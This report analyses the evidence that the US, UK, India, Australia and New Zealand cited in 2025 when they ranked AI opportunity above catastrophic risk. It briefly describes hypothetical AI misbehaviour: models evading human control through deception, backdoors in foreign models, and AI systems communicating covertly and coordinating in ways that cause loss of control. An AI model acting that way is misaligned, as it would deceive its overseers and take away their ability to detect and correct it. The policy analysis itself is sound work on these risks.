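# The evidence governments cited when they put AI opportunity ahead of catastrophic risk in 2025

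## What changed in 2025 and what counts as evidence for it

In 2025 the United States, Britain and several other countries made economic growth, wider use of artificial intelligence (AI) and competition with rival countries the main aims of their AI policies. They treated catastrophic risk as a constraint on those aims or as a separate matter for security agencies. Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, large-scale cyberattack or loss of human control. This ranking can be called "opportunity-first policy". Its defenders offered forecasts of higher productivity, comparisons with China, the view that AI will change society as gradually as electricity did, and the claim that predictions of doom had already failed. These are all empirical claims that a reader can check.

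Two years earlier, many of the same governments had described the danger in strong terms. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a joint text there, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" by the harm they could do: making chemical,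 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. He told the Commerce Secretary to have companies report their safety test results for such models, starting with any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both texts also praised AI's benefits, so the change in 2025 was in how governments ranked the benefits against the risks.

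### Misuse, loss of control and systemic harm

Specialists usually sort the risks of AI by how the harm comes about. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired a group of 96 experts who reviewed the research for governments. Their *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2026 edition keeps these categories, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

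Misuse covers intentional harm, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Malfunctions cause unintended harm, and the most serious is loss of control, a hypothetical future in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic harm comes from society's widespread use of AI rather than from any single model's abilities. For instance, if many hospitals and banks depend on the same few systems, one fault could disable them all at once.

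These categories don't measure how large a harm is. A chatbot's wrong medical advice is a malfunction, and copyright infringement counts as a systemic risk, yet neither is a catastrophe. A government can therefore remove bias from a testing body's remit without changing the body's work on catastrophic risk. It can also keep working on the risk from biological weapons while it stops working on loss of control.

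The evidence also differs between the categories. Testers can measure part of the misuse risk today by asking a model to plan the production of a biological weapon and comparing its plan with those of human experts. For loss of control they have only indirect evidence, such as signs that models are acquiring the abilities it would require. Bengio and his colleagues described the resulting problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but those that wait for strong evidence may find that they can no longer prepare. Anyone who says the evidence is too weak to act on is accepting the risk of waiting.

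### The events of 2025

The first document of the year was the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), or the UK Action Plan, published on 13 January. Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. It makes 50 recommendations on computing power, data, adoption and national companies.

Donald Trump returned to the American presidency a week later and revoked Biden's order on his first day, 20 January, according to a note to the US Code on the legal site CounselStack. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which makes American "global AI dominance" the aim of national policy and gives the President's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

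The International AI Safety Report was published on 29 January, according to its UK government (2025) page. Britain had commissioned Bengio to lead it after the Bletchley summit, and the British AI Safety Institute hosted its secretariat. Bengio timed publication for the next summit in that series, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants and focused mainly on innovation, investment, sustainability and access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025).

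US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as GZERO Media reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He refused to sign the closing statement (Deseret News, 2025). Britain did not sign either, and complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. The refusals are weak evidence of what either government thought about catastrophic risk, because the statement concerned open, inclusive and ethical AI.

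Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. On 23 July the Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), referred to here as the US Action Plan. The House Science Committee (2026) later described it in a hearing paper as the response to the January order.

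The dates affect what each document could have drawn on. Clifford's plan and Trump's order came out before the finished International AI Safety Report, although an interim version had been public since May 2024. The US Action Plan came out almost six months after the full report.

### The renaming of the two institutes

Both institutes tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities. Kyle announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and excludes bias and freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Kyle also promised the institute's work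 "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted one sceptic, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. He thought the government was turning from safety towards national security. The examples in the press release gave his view some support, since they all concerned misuse rather than loss of control.

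Kyle filled that gap ten days later in a written statement, which the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025). He cited the International AI Safety Report on the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He added that Britain must not ignore such risks and that the institute would be critical to addressing them. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, still says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. A mission statement reveals little about budgets or which tests the staff run, but the public record fits Kyle's account of a new emphasis better than it fits an abandonment of work on catastrophic risk.

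The United States explained its change more sharply. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security", but he gave no example. CAISI would test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, compare American systems with foreign ones and look for backdoors in the foreign ones. It would also represent the United States abroad against regulation that the department considered burdensome. Biden's order to make companies report their test results was no longer in force.

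Lutnick's department also wrote that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" sets a standard of evidence. Testers can meet it for misuse by showing what a model enables a person to do, but they can hardly demonstrate loss of control before it happens. It remained unclear how strictly CAISI would apply this standard. In July the White House gave CAISI a part in research on how to control AI systems, according to AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

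Commentators disagreed about what the announcement meant. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw the new name as a sign of a shift from long-term risk mitigation to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the institute's core mission would continue. Both were partly right, since testing for weapons and cyberattack continued but the department had changed its stated purpose.

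### Four grades of official evidence

This report grades the support a government gives for a claim about AI in four ways: a cited source, a figure without a source, an assertion about what the evidence shows, or nothing. It grades each claim separately because one document can contain several grades, and the UK Action Plan alone contains three.

Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, and a footnote cites *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, by the consultancy Public First. This counts as a cited source because readers can find the study, see who produced it and check whether its method supports the number. The number could still be wrong, but readers would be able to discover the error. For the claim that AI assistants free up to 20% of an employee's time, Clifford cited only "Business leader interviews, August 2024". Nobody outside the government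 can consult those interviews, so the footnote does little to support the claim.

Clifford stated, without giving a source, that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and he expected similar growth by 2029. That is growth of about 6.3 times a year. Yet in a footnote on public research computers he assumed 4 times a year, which is also Bengio's estimate for recent frontier models and amounts to a factor of about 1,000 over five years. The larger figure may be correct for a particular pair of models, but without a source readers cannot tell which pair. The choice between the two rates changes the forecast for 2029 tenfold.

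Officials sometimes describe the state of the evidence without citing any. Clifford wrote, "My judgement is that experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue," but named no survey or expert. Sixteen days later, Bengio's group reported that experts were divided between expecting slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. Clifford also argued that Britain faced an "asymmetric bet", in which investing too little was more dangerous than investing too much. He reasoned that if progress slowed, today's AI would still repay the investment, and if it continued, countries without a stake would have no say in how AI developed. This argument leaves out harm from the technology itself, so it cannot show how much attention catastrophic risk deserves.

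The word "risk" does not appear in Executive Order 14179, and "safe" appears only in the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Trump described earlier policies as barriers to innovation but did not discuss the dangers Biden had cited to justify them. How much this silence means depends on the kind of document and its date. Executive orders are short instructions and seldom review research, so an omission there is weaker evidence than one in a long national strategy. Silence also does not prove that the government was unaware of the research. Saif M. Khan, a US Department of Commerce official, sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, so the government had access to that work whether or not the President's advisers read it. Silence shows only that a document does not address the evidence.

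### Stated reasons and real motives

Governments may have acted for reasons other than the ones they published. Kyle's press release on the renaming also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to bring AI into British public services, and it came three days after Britain had sided with the United States in Paris. These facts could suggest that commercial hopes or the American alliance mattered more to ministers than any finding about risk. Carvao drew a similar inference from the American renaming. Such inferences may be correct, but published plans and press releases cannot confirm them without internal papers or testimony from the people involved.

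This report examines the reasons governments gave and how well the evidence supports them. Whether a minister sincerely believes an argument or has other motives for making it doesn't affect how sound it is. Officials also reuse one another's reasons. In February, Vance asserted in Paris that heavy regulation would paralyse a promising technology, and in July the White House repeated the point in the US Action Plan, citing his speech in a footnote.

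## What the American and British documents cite and say about catastrophic risk

The White House cited Vance's speech in the US Action Plan to support its claim that heavy regulation would paralyse AI. Vance made the same claim in the speech but gave no evidence for it. The other references in the American and British plans are to laws, official memoranda, labour-market surveys and one forecast of economic growth. Neither government cited a study of catastrophic risk or argued that the risk was small.

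### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, made many factual claims in about fifteen minutes and named no sources. He said that the United States led the world in AI and had every part of the industry, from chip design to finished applications. He said that small firms faced endless legal costs under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and that some blocked European users to avoid them. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. He also recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

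He predicted that AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine unless overregulation prevented it. He also predicted that AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings".

His one large figure was an estimate that about $700 billion would be spent on AI in 2028. He did not say who had made the estimate. He expected more than half of the money to go to the United States, and he credited the country's open regulatory environment. Even an accurate forecast would not show that light regulation had attracted the money, since the United States also has the largest technology companies and plenty of investors. It would not be evidence about safety either, and if anything, more investment brings more powerful models sooner.

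In his main argument about safety, Vance told the other leaders that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often came from established companies. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The reasoning is that a large company can absorb the cost of complying with a rule while a start-up may not survive it, so regulation can shield the large company from competition.

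This is a good reason to distrust what companies say about their own regulation, but a company with a selfish motive can still be right about the dangers it describes. The argument also depends on how a government writes the rule. Vance took his examples from laws on data protection and online content, and he complained that the GDPR burdened small firms especially. Biden's reporting requirement started at 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the richest developers could afford, so it would have applied to the incumbents and not to start-ups.

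Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, was in Paris that week. In *Emergency blog post*, he shared Vance's worry about companies shaping the rules in their own favour but gave two replies. The first was that company leaders kept raising the alarm about catastrophic risk even though they had little incentive to do so under Trump. That is open to doubt, since a company may also gain from the impression that it has built something immensely powerful. His second reply, that warnings also came from outside the industry, is stronger. These included the International AI Safety Report, which he considered well protected from industry influence. Bengio's group had published it less than two weeks earlier, and Vance did not mention it.

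The speech is best known for Vance's remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He closed more carefully, saying that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window" but that "focus matters", and the focus should now be on opportunity. He had just described holding a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He then described AI as another thing that could be seen as dangerous.

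With this comparison, Vance treated the danger of AI as depending on who holds it. Consistent with this view, he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from acquiring threatening capabilities. The comparison works for misuse but does not cover loss of control, where the harm would come from the system itself, whoever owned it.

Listeners disagreed about how much the closing caveat meant. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech as a complete rejection of precautionary regulation in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Brundage thought the caveat acknowledged a real problem. He inferred, admittedly by reading between the lines, that Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks, since Vance had played down all the others. Vance named no extreme risk and proposed no rule for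 one, so R Street's reading is closer to his words. The plan the White House published in July is better evidence of what the administration was prepared to do.

### The thirty footnotes of the US Action Plan

All 30 footnotes in the plan refer to material from the US government itself. The table sorts them by type.

| Type of source | Footnotes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 14 | Communications Act of 1934, Clean Air Act, TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 |
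| Executive orders | 9 | Trump's order of January 2025, Biden's revoked order of 2023 |
| Official memoranda | 3 | Rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI |
| Publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 2 | A risk management framework, a study of deepfake detection |
| Speeches | 1 | Vance in Paris |
| Web articles | 1 | Energy Department article on environmental permits |

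None of these is an economic projection or an assessment of risk. The two NIST documents come closest. One is the *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, a guide that helps organisations identify and manage the risks of their AI systems. The White House cited it only because it wanted NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The other, published in January 2025, evaluates software that detects AI-generated fake images and recordings. It is the only technical research in the footnotes, so fake evidence in court is the only danger for which the plan cites a study.

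Notes 27 to 29 concern environmental rules and reviews but are not evidence about environmental harm. Notes 27 and 28 are the Clean Air Act and the 1980 law on cleaning up hazardous waste. The White House listed both among the laws whose regulations agencies should streamline or reduce so that companies could build data centres faster. Note 29 is an Energy Department article about PermitAI, a project that uses AI to speed up environmental reviews.

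The plan's largest claims have no footnotes. On the plan's first page, the White House wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", and said AI would complement Americans' work, not replace it. On this report's four-grade scale, these claims are assertions. The plan doesn't estimate how much AI will add to growth.

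The White House asked for some of the missing evidence. It recommended that NIST lead efforts to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. It also wanted the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs and pay to retrain workers displaced by AI. These requests are sensible, but they concern facts that the White House had already assumed in the plan's introduction.

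The plan also changed Vance's claim slightly. He had said in Paris that to "restrict" AI development now would paralyse the technology. The White House applied his words to restriction by "onerous regulation". Hardly anyone favours onerous regulation, so the revised claim is easier to accept, but it leaves open the main dispute, which is about which rules are onerous. Neither Vance nor the White House examined a safety rule to find out what burden it would impose.

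### How the White House drafted the plan

Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names them as the authors. Dean Ball, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, did most of the writing, by his own account in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview recorded shortly after he left the government.

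Ball's account helps explain the footnotes. He wanted recommendations that agencies could carry out at once with the money and legal powers they already had, and the plan contains more than 90 of them. Many of the statutes in the notes are there to show an agency which law allows it to act. Such a plan needs fewer research citations, but without any, readers have no way to check the claims in the introduction.

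The plan drew on evidence that its notes do not cite. The White House had asked the public for suggestions and received more than 10,000 comments. Ball found some of them extremely useful, and he mentioned specific proposals on electricity for data centres. He had done most of his own research before he joined the White House. Readers cannot tell from the notes which comments or studies influenced the plan, or whether any of them dealt with catastrophic risk.

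Ball also limited who could comment on what. He had a draft close to the published version by late April and spent the next two and a half months working through it with the agencies. Each agency received only the passages that concerned it, so 20 to 40 separate negotiations ran in parallel. White House offices saw the whole text about a month before publication. The agencies saw the whole text just before publication, and Ball asked them to approve only their own parts. He feared that a wider review would cause leaks and delay.

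This method helped correct details, but it gave most agencies no chance to question the balance between opportunity and risk. The Commerce Department was an exception, because so many recommendations named it that it received almost the entire plan. CAISI, the government's own testing body, is part of that department and may have had a chance to comment. Ball described the President's objective for the plan as American AI dominance and added, "That's it. Period," so the balance was not his to decide in any case.

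Ball, the plan's main drafter, knew the arguments about catastrophic risk well. In November 2024, before he entered the government, he had written about how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously, and he told Statecraft that he still believed in that thesis. He argued that Republicans were well placed to care about AI safety because many of its concerns come down to values and to keeping humans in control. It is therefore unlikely that the plan omits loss of control because he was unaware of it. He did not explain the omission in the interview.

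### What the US Action Plan says about danger

The White House wrote in the plan that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes a system's behaviour hard to predict. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would lead the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

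Researchers who worry about loss of control ask for the same work, but the White House gave a different reason for it. It said that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake", and that understanding them better would let the United States use them to their fullest potential. A programme justified by military usefulness might end once the systems are reliable enough to deploy, even if nobody yet knows how to control more capable ones.

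In a later section on weapons, the White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the ...", such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that CAISI test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests up to date. The White House cited no source for these warnings, just as it cited none for its promises of prosperity.

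The White House also argued that because the United States leads in AI, the dangerous abilities of American models today are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have soon. Testing those models would show the government what to defend against while it still has time. This is a sound argument for testing, but it assumes that adversaries will get these abilities later than American companies do. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If such a model had a dangerous ability, an adversary would have it on the day of release. The plan's section on open models lists their benefits to start-ups, businesses and researchers and mentions no risks.

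The plan is most specific about biology. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a terrorist who had used AI to design a pathogen might do the same. Suppliers can reduce this danger by comparing each order with the genetic sequences of known threats and checking who the customer is. The White House wanted to require every institution that receives federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that do both. It asked for enforcement rather than voluntary promises, and for a system that would let suppliers share information about suspicious customers. These measures would help whether or not AI was used to design the pathogen. The purchasing requirement would not apply to buyers without federal funding, and the White House did not propose requiring every supplier to screen orders and customers.

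The White House was more optimistic about cyberattacks. It expected AI to become more useful to both attackers and defenders, and said that operators of critical infrastructure who adopt AI defences "can stay ahead of emerging threats". It gave no evidence that defenders would gain more than attackers. It proposed a centre for operators to share information about threats, and asked agencies to add AI failures to their existing emergency plans.

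The plan does not list loss of control among the dangers. The nearest phrase is in the introduction, where the White House promised to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The plan does consider models that might work against their users, but only models from adversaries. CAISI was to examine foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways of gaining access or changing a model's behaviour) and "other malicious behavior". The White House did not ask for an equivalent search for unintended aims in American models, although it had admitted that developers could not fully explain their own models. The research on control might eventually produce tests for such aims.

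The plan's recommendations are not binding. Ball called it a "should" document with no "shalls". None of its recommendations would require an American developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, report the results or delay a release.

### The nineteen footnotes of the UK Action Plan

Clifford drew on a wider range of sources than the White House did. Of the 19 notes in the plan the UK government published, seven refer to official or publicly funded work, such as a labour-market survey and a report by the Bank for International Settlements. Four refer to academics and research institutes, including Stanford University's annual *AI Index*. Three refer to outside organisations with an interest in policy: the consultancy that produced the £400 billion estimate, the Tony Blair Institute and a lobby group for start-ups. Two set out Clifford's assumptions about computing power. The last three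 cite material the public cannot see: two cite his interviews with business leaders, and one cites internal estimates by Kyle's department.

Ten of the notes concern skills and recruitment, and none refers to research on catastrophic risk. Clifford used the only note in the section on regulation and safety to support his claims that poor regulation could slow the adoption of AI in medicine and that good regulation had helped financial start-ups and the British cybersecurity industry.

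Clifford nevertheless strongly supported the AI Safety Institute, as it was still called. He recommended that the government continue to fund and expand the institute's research, including its tests of models and its work on how society can withstand harm from AI. He credited it with being the first such institute to test frontier models before their release. He also asked for more grants for outside safety researchers. He called it "essential to act quickly" to make clear how the government would regulate frontier models, and he wanted any new rules to protect the trust and cooperation the institute had built.

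Clifford did not describe the harm that the institute was there to prevent. He wrote that the government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI", but he did not mention biological weapons, AI-enabled cyberattack or loss of control. Elsewhere, he often used "risk" to mean something that the government should accept more of. He suggested that a central regulator might need a "higher risk tolerance" than existing ones, and he concluded that ministers must be ready to "absorb some risk".

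The omission is odd given Clifford's forecasts. He expected that systems would "very soon" be able to take an objective, make a plan and act on it. He also thought that AI could be a dominant factor in national security by 2029. People who worry about loss of control have similar expectations, and they worry because a system that plans and acts on its own gives its operators less opportunity to notice and correct an error. Clifford concluded instead that Britain needed its own leading AI companies, so that it could share in the profits and influence how others use the technology, including their approach to safety.

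The UK government went further than Clifford in its formal response, published the same day. It accepted his recommendation on the institute and promised to consult on legislation that would protect people in Britain from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models and give companies the certainty they needed to grow. The government did not define "critical risks" either. It intended to make the institute a statutory body, meaning one that Parliament establishes in law, and gave spring 2025 as the timetable for this work.

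The White House named the weapons it feared but relied on developers to cooperate with its tests. The British government promised a law on the most powerful models without naming the harms it would address. Counting the dangers named in each document would make the American approach look more cautious, although only Britain proposed such a law.

### Whether the plans kept or dropped the serious risks

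Several specialists in AI security thought the US Action Plan had kept the important parts of safety policy under another name. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, for the Institute for Law & AI, that the White House had correctly identified the possibility of new national security risks. He also praised its recommendations on interpretability, protecting AI laboratories from theft and preparing for emergencies. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed much the same recommendations and counted 17 mentions of CAISI, whose survival had been in doubt weeks earlier.

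Supporters of this reading could add that the work may be more likely to survive a change of government as part of national security than as "AI safety", because it could draw support from both parties. After the Paris speech, Brundage suggested that security was in some respects "the new safety". He wrote that safety had acquired a bad reputation in some political circles, while neither party wanted China or Russia to steal American AI.

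Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, two of the IAPS researchers who praised parts of the plan, also thought that the White House had neglected the hardest problem. They wrote that the plan's focus on a race with China played down a possible "shared competitor", meaning powerful AI systems outside any human's control. They suggested that the United States and China might need to agree on common limits, such as requiring models to keep reasoning in ordinary language so that people can read the reasoning and notice when something is wrong. Their colleague Oscar Delaney objected that the plan provided for close monitoring of foreign developers but little openness from American ones, whose unreleased models are further ahead.

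Jenny Marron, also at IAPS, observed that the three executive orders Trump issued with the plan all dealt with promoting and accelerating AI. No orders backed the security recommendations, at a time when agencies were losing staff and money. Bullock similarly wrote that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Both comments date from the week the plan was published, so they identify a weakness in the plan rather than a failure to carry it out.

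The favourable reading is right about misuse. The White House named the main weapons, assigned the testing to a particular body and proposed a specific defence against biological attack. In Britain, the institute kept its work and gained a promise of legislation. The critics have the better case on loss of control. The White House recommended some of the relevant research but left out the main reason for doing it, and Clifford did not mention loss of control. Kyle made up for the British omission in February, when he told Parliament that danger could come from the models themselves.

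The omission matters because the two kinds of danger call for different policies. If the threat is a hostile state or a terrorist with a powerful model, it makes sense to stay ahead, guard the technology and deny it to others. But a lead over China does not protect against an American system that its own developers cannot control, and the pressure to keep the lead could leave them less time to test it. The White House could have argued that such a system is too unlikely or too distant to affect policy in 2025, but the plan contains no such argument.

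## How other national strategies of 2025 describe catastrophic risk

Australia, New Zealand and India also published national AI plans in the second half of 2025, and all three put growth and adoption first. India named loss of control as a risk. Australia warned of "new and unknown threats" without describing them, and New Zealand named no catastrophic risk. None cited evidence that such risks are small.

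New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025, and the Government of India published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November. The Australian Government announced its National AI Plan on 2 December, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. The plan's chapter on risk is *Keep Australians safe*.

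| Government | Severe or irreversible harm | Loss of control | Source for the judgement of risk | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government of India | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; lethal autonomous weapons | Named, with its own subsection | A RAND report on loss of control; a survey of AI researchers on the pace of progress | Human oversight in sensitive sectors, an incident database, research by an AI Safety Institute, no separate AI law for now |
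| Australian Government | "New and unknown threats"; artificial general intelligence as a future threat | Not named | None for severe risk; a Treasury review for consumer protection | A new AI Safety Institute, existing law, existing crisis plans |
| MBIE, New Zealand | Not named | Not named | None | Guidance for businesses, existing law |

### India names loss of control

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft the guidelines, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. An earlier draft had received more than 2,500 public comments. The committee wrote that the primary goal "at this stage" was to use AI for economic growth, inclusive development, resilience and global competitiveness. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that responsible innovation should come before caution, "all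 other things being equal". Because of that condition, the principle doesn't apply when one course of action carries a risk of catastrophe and another doesn't.

The committee listed loss of control among six categories of risk and wrote that it could disrupt public order and safety. It also warned that advanced AI systems might communicate covertly with one another and cooperate in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". In its endnotes, it cited a July 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on preparing for emergencies in which people lose control of AI. It also cited a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues to support its statement that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in fields such as scientific research within a decade.

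On the four-grade scale, India therefore cited a source for a risk that the White House and Clifford had left out of their plans. The committee did not use either source to estimate how likely loss of control was or how much harm it could do.

Its remedies suit a narrower problem than the one it described. It proposed that people be able to review and override AI decisions at critical points. For systems that work too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and built-in limits. It also recommended monitoring, testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors. These measures help when a trading program goes wrong and somebody can see and stop it, but they would help less against systems that coordinate covertly, because the supervisor would first have to notice that anything was wrong.

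The committee was also unclear about how binding the remedies should be. It recommended that India "require" human oversight, especially in sensitive sectors, but saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It cited no source for that assessment. It told regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they proved necessary. It said voluntary measures might become compulsory as the industry matured, and its action plan lists new laws for emerging risks as a long-term task.

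In an annexe, the committee compared other countries' rules. It described the European Union's AI Act as imposing strict requirements on high-risk uses, and Japan's AI law of May 2025 as relying on non-binding guidelines and voluntary compliance. India's approach is much closer to Japan's.

India's committee wanted a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", and it proposed a national database to which organisations could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. Such a database is good for learning about common harms, such as deepfakes or biased hiring software, but it cannot record a catastrophe in time to prevent it. Near misses could give some warning, but the committee used two definitions of an incident that treat them differently. In the main text it quoted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts only events that lead to harm,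 while in the glossary it also counted malfunctions that could cause harm. If India adopts the OECD's definition, the database may omit cases in which a system escapes its operators' control for an hour but does no damage.

Lutnick's department created the same difficulty when it limited CAISI to "demonstrable risks". The Indian committee did more to deal with it. It recommended foresight research and simulation exercises, and it asked India's new AI Safety Institute to test systems and analyse emerging risks before they cause harm.

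The government's summaries were less consistent than the guidelines. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of the risks. These examples did not include loss of control, which reappeared two months later in the Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

### Australia gives the risk to an institute without powers

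Australia had been considering much stricter rules. In the same annexe, the Indian committee listed it as still discussing mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. A month later, the Australian government dropped the idea and chose to rely on existing law. The University of Melbourne's *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* called this "a major reversal". The change suited the primary goal of the government's *National AI Plan*, which was to attract international investment in data centres. The plan, by the responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton, puts "capturing the opportunities" first among its three goals.

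The Australian government justified relying on existing law by citing the country's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". Its main supporting evidence was a Treasury review, which concluded that Australians have the same strong consumer protections for AI products as for any others. That finding is a good reason not to write a new consumer law for AI, but it has little bearing on catastrophic risk. Consumer law protects the buyer of a faulty product, and the victims of a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid have usually bought nothing from the developer.

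The government said little about severe risks. It expected AI to worsen existing national security risks and to create new ones. The Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms and their parts), but the government did not say what it feared from the combination. It also wrote that its security agencies were working with partner countries on emerging threats, "such as the future prospect" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The government did not explain why AGI would be a threat. It may have been thinking of loss of control, or of a hostile state getting AGI first. It mentioned the International AI Safety Report as an example of international cooperation but did not cite the report's findings on either danger.

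The new AI Safety Institute is to open in 2026 with A$29.9 million, according to SBS's *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. It will study what the government calls upstream risks and downstream harms. Upstream risks come from a model's abilities and from how developers build and train it. An example would be a model's ability to help design a pathogen. Downstream harms are the effects on people when someone uses the system, such as money lost to AI-assisted fraud.

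The institute will monitor, test and advise, while existing regulators keep the power to enforce the law. This division works best for products that use AI. If AI software in a medical device gives dangerous advice, the regulator of therapeutic goods can act on the institute's findings. However, the government named no regulator with authority over the models themselves. If the institute discovered that a model had a dangerous ability, it could tell ministers, but the plan gives it no power to delay the model's release.

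Ministers could ask Parliament for new powers. The government promised it "will not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms call for more regulation. It did not say what kind of test result would persuade it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping the promise. It also said it would use its existing crisis management framework for major AI incidents and consider how the framework should apply to harms from AI, preparation that limits the damage after an incident has begun.

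India and Australia have similar arrangements, although India was more open about loss of control. Each has an institute that studies dangerous AI and older laws that other bodies enforce. In both countries, the institute would have to persuade a minister or a regulator to act on a warning about a model.

### New Zealand treats risk as a barrier to adoption

New Zealand was the last OECD member to publish an AI strategy, and its government wanted businesses to catch up. It chose to promote using AI over developing foundation models, which often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and favours large economies. This is a sensible economic choice, and it may partly explain why the strategy leaves out catastrophic risk, since a small country that builds no frontier models has little influence over how others build them.

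An AI model may cause harm outside the country where it was made. For example, a criminal could use an American or Chinese model to attack a hospital in Auckland. Faster adoption of AI would also add to systemic risk, because more of New Zealand's businesses would depend on a few foreign systems. The government could have prepared for both dangers without building its own model.

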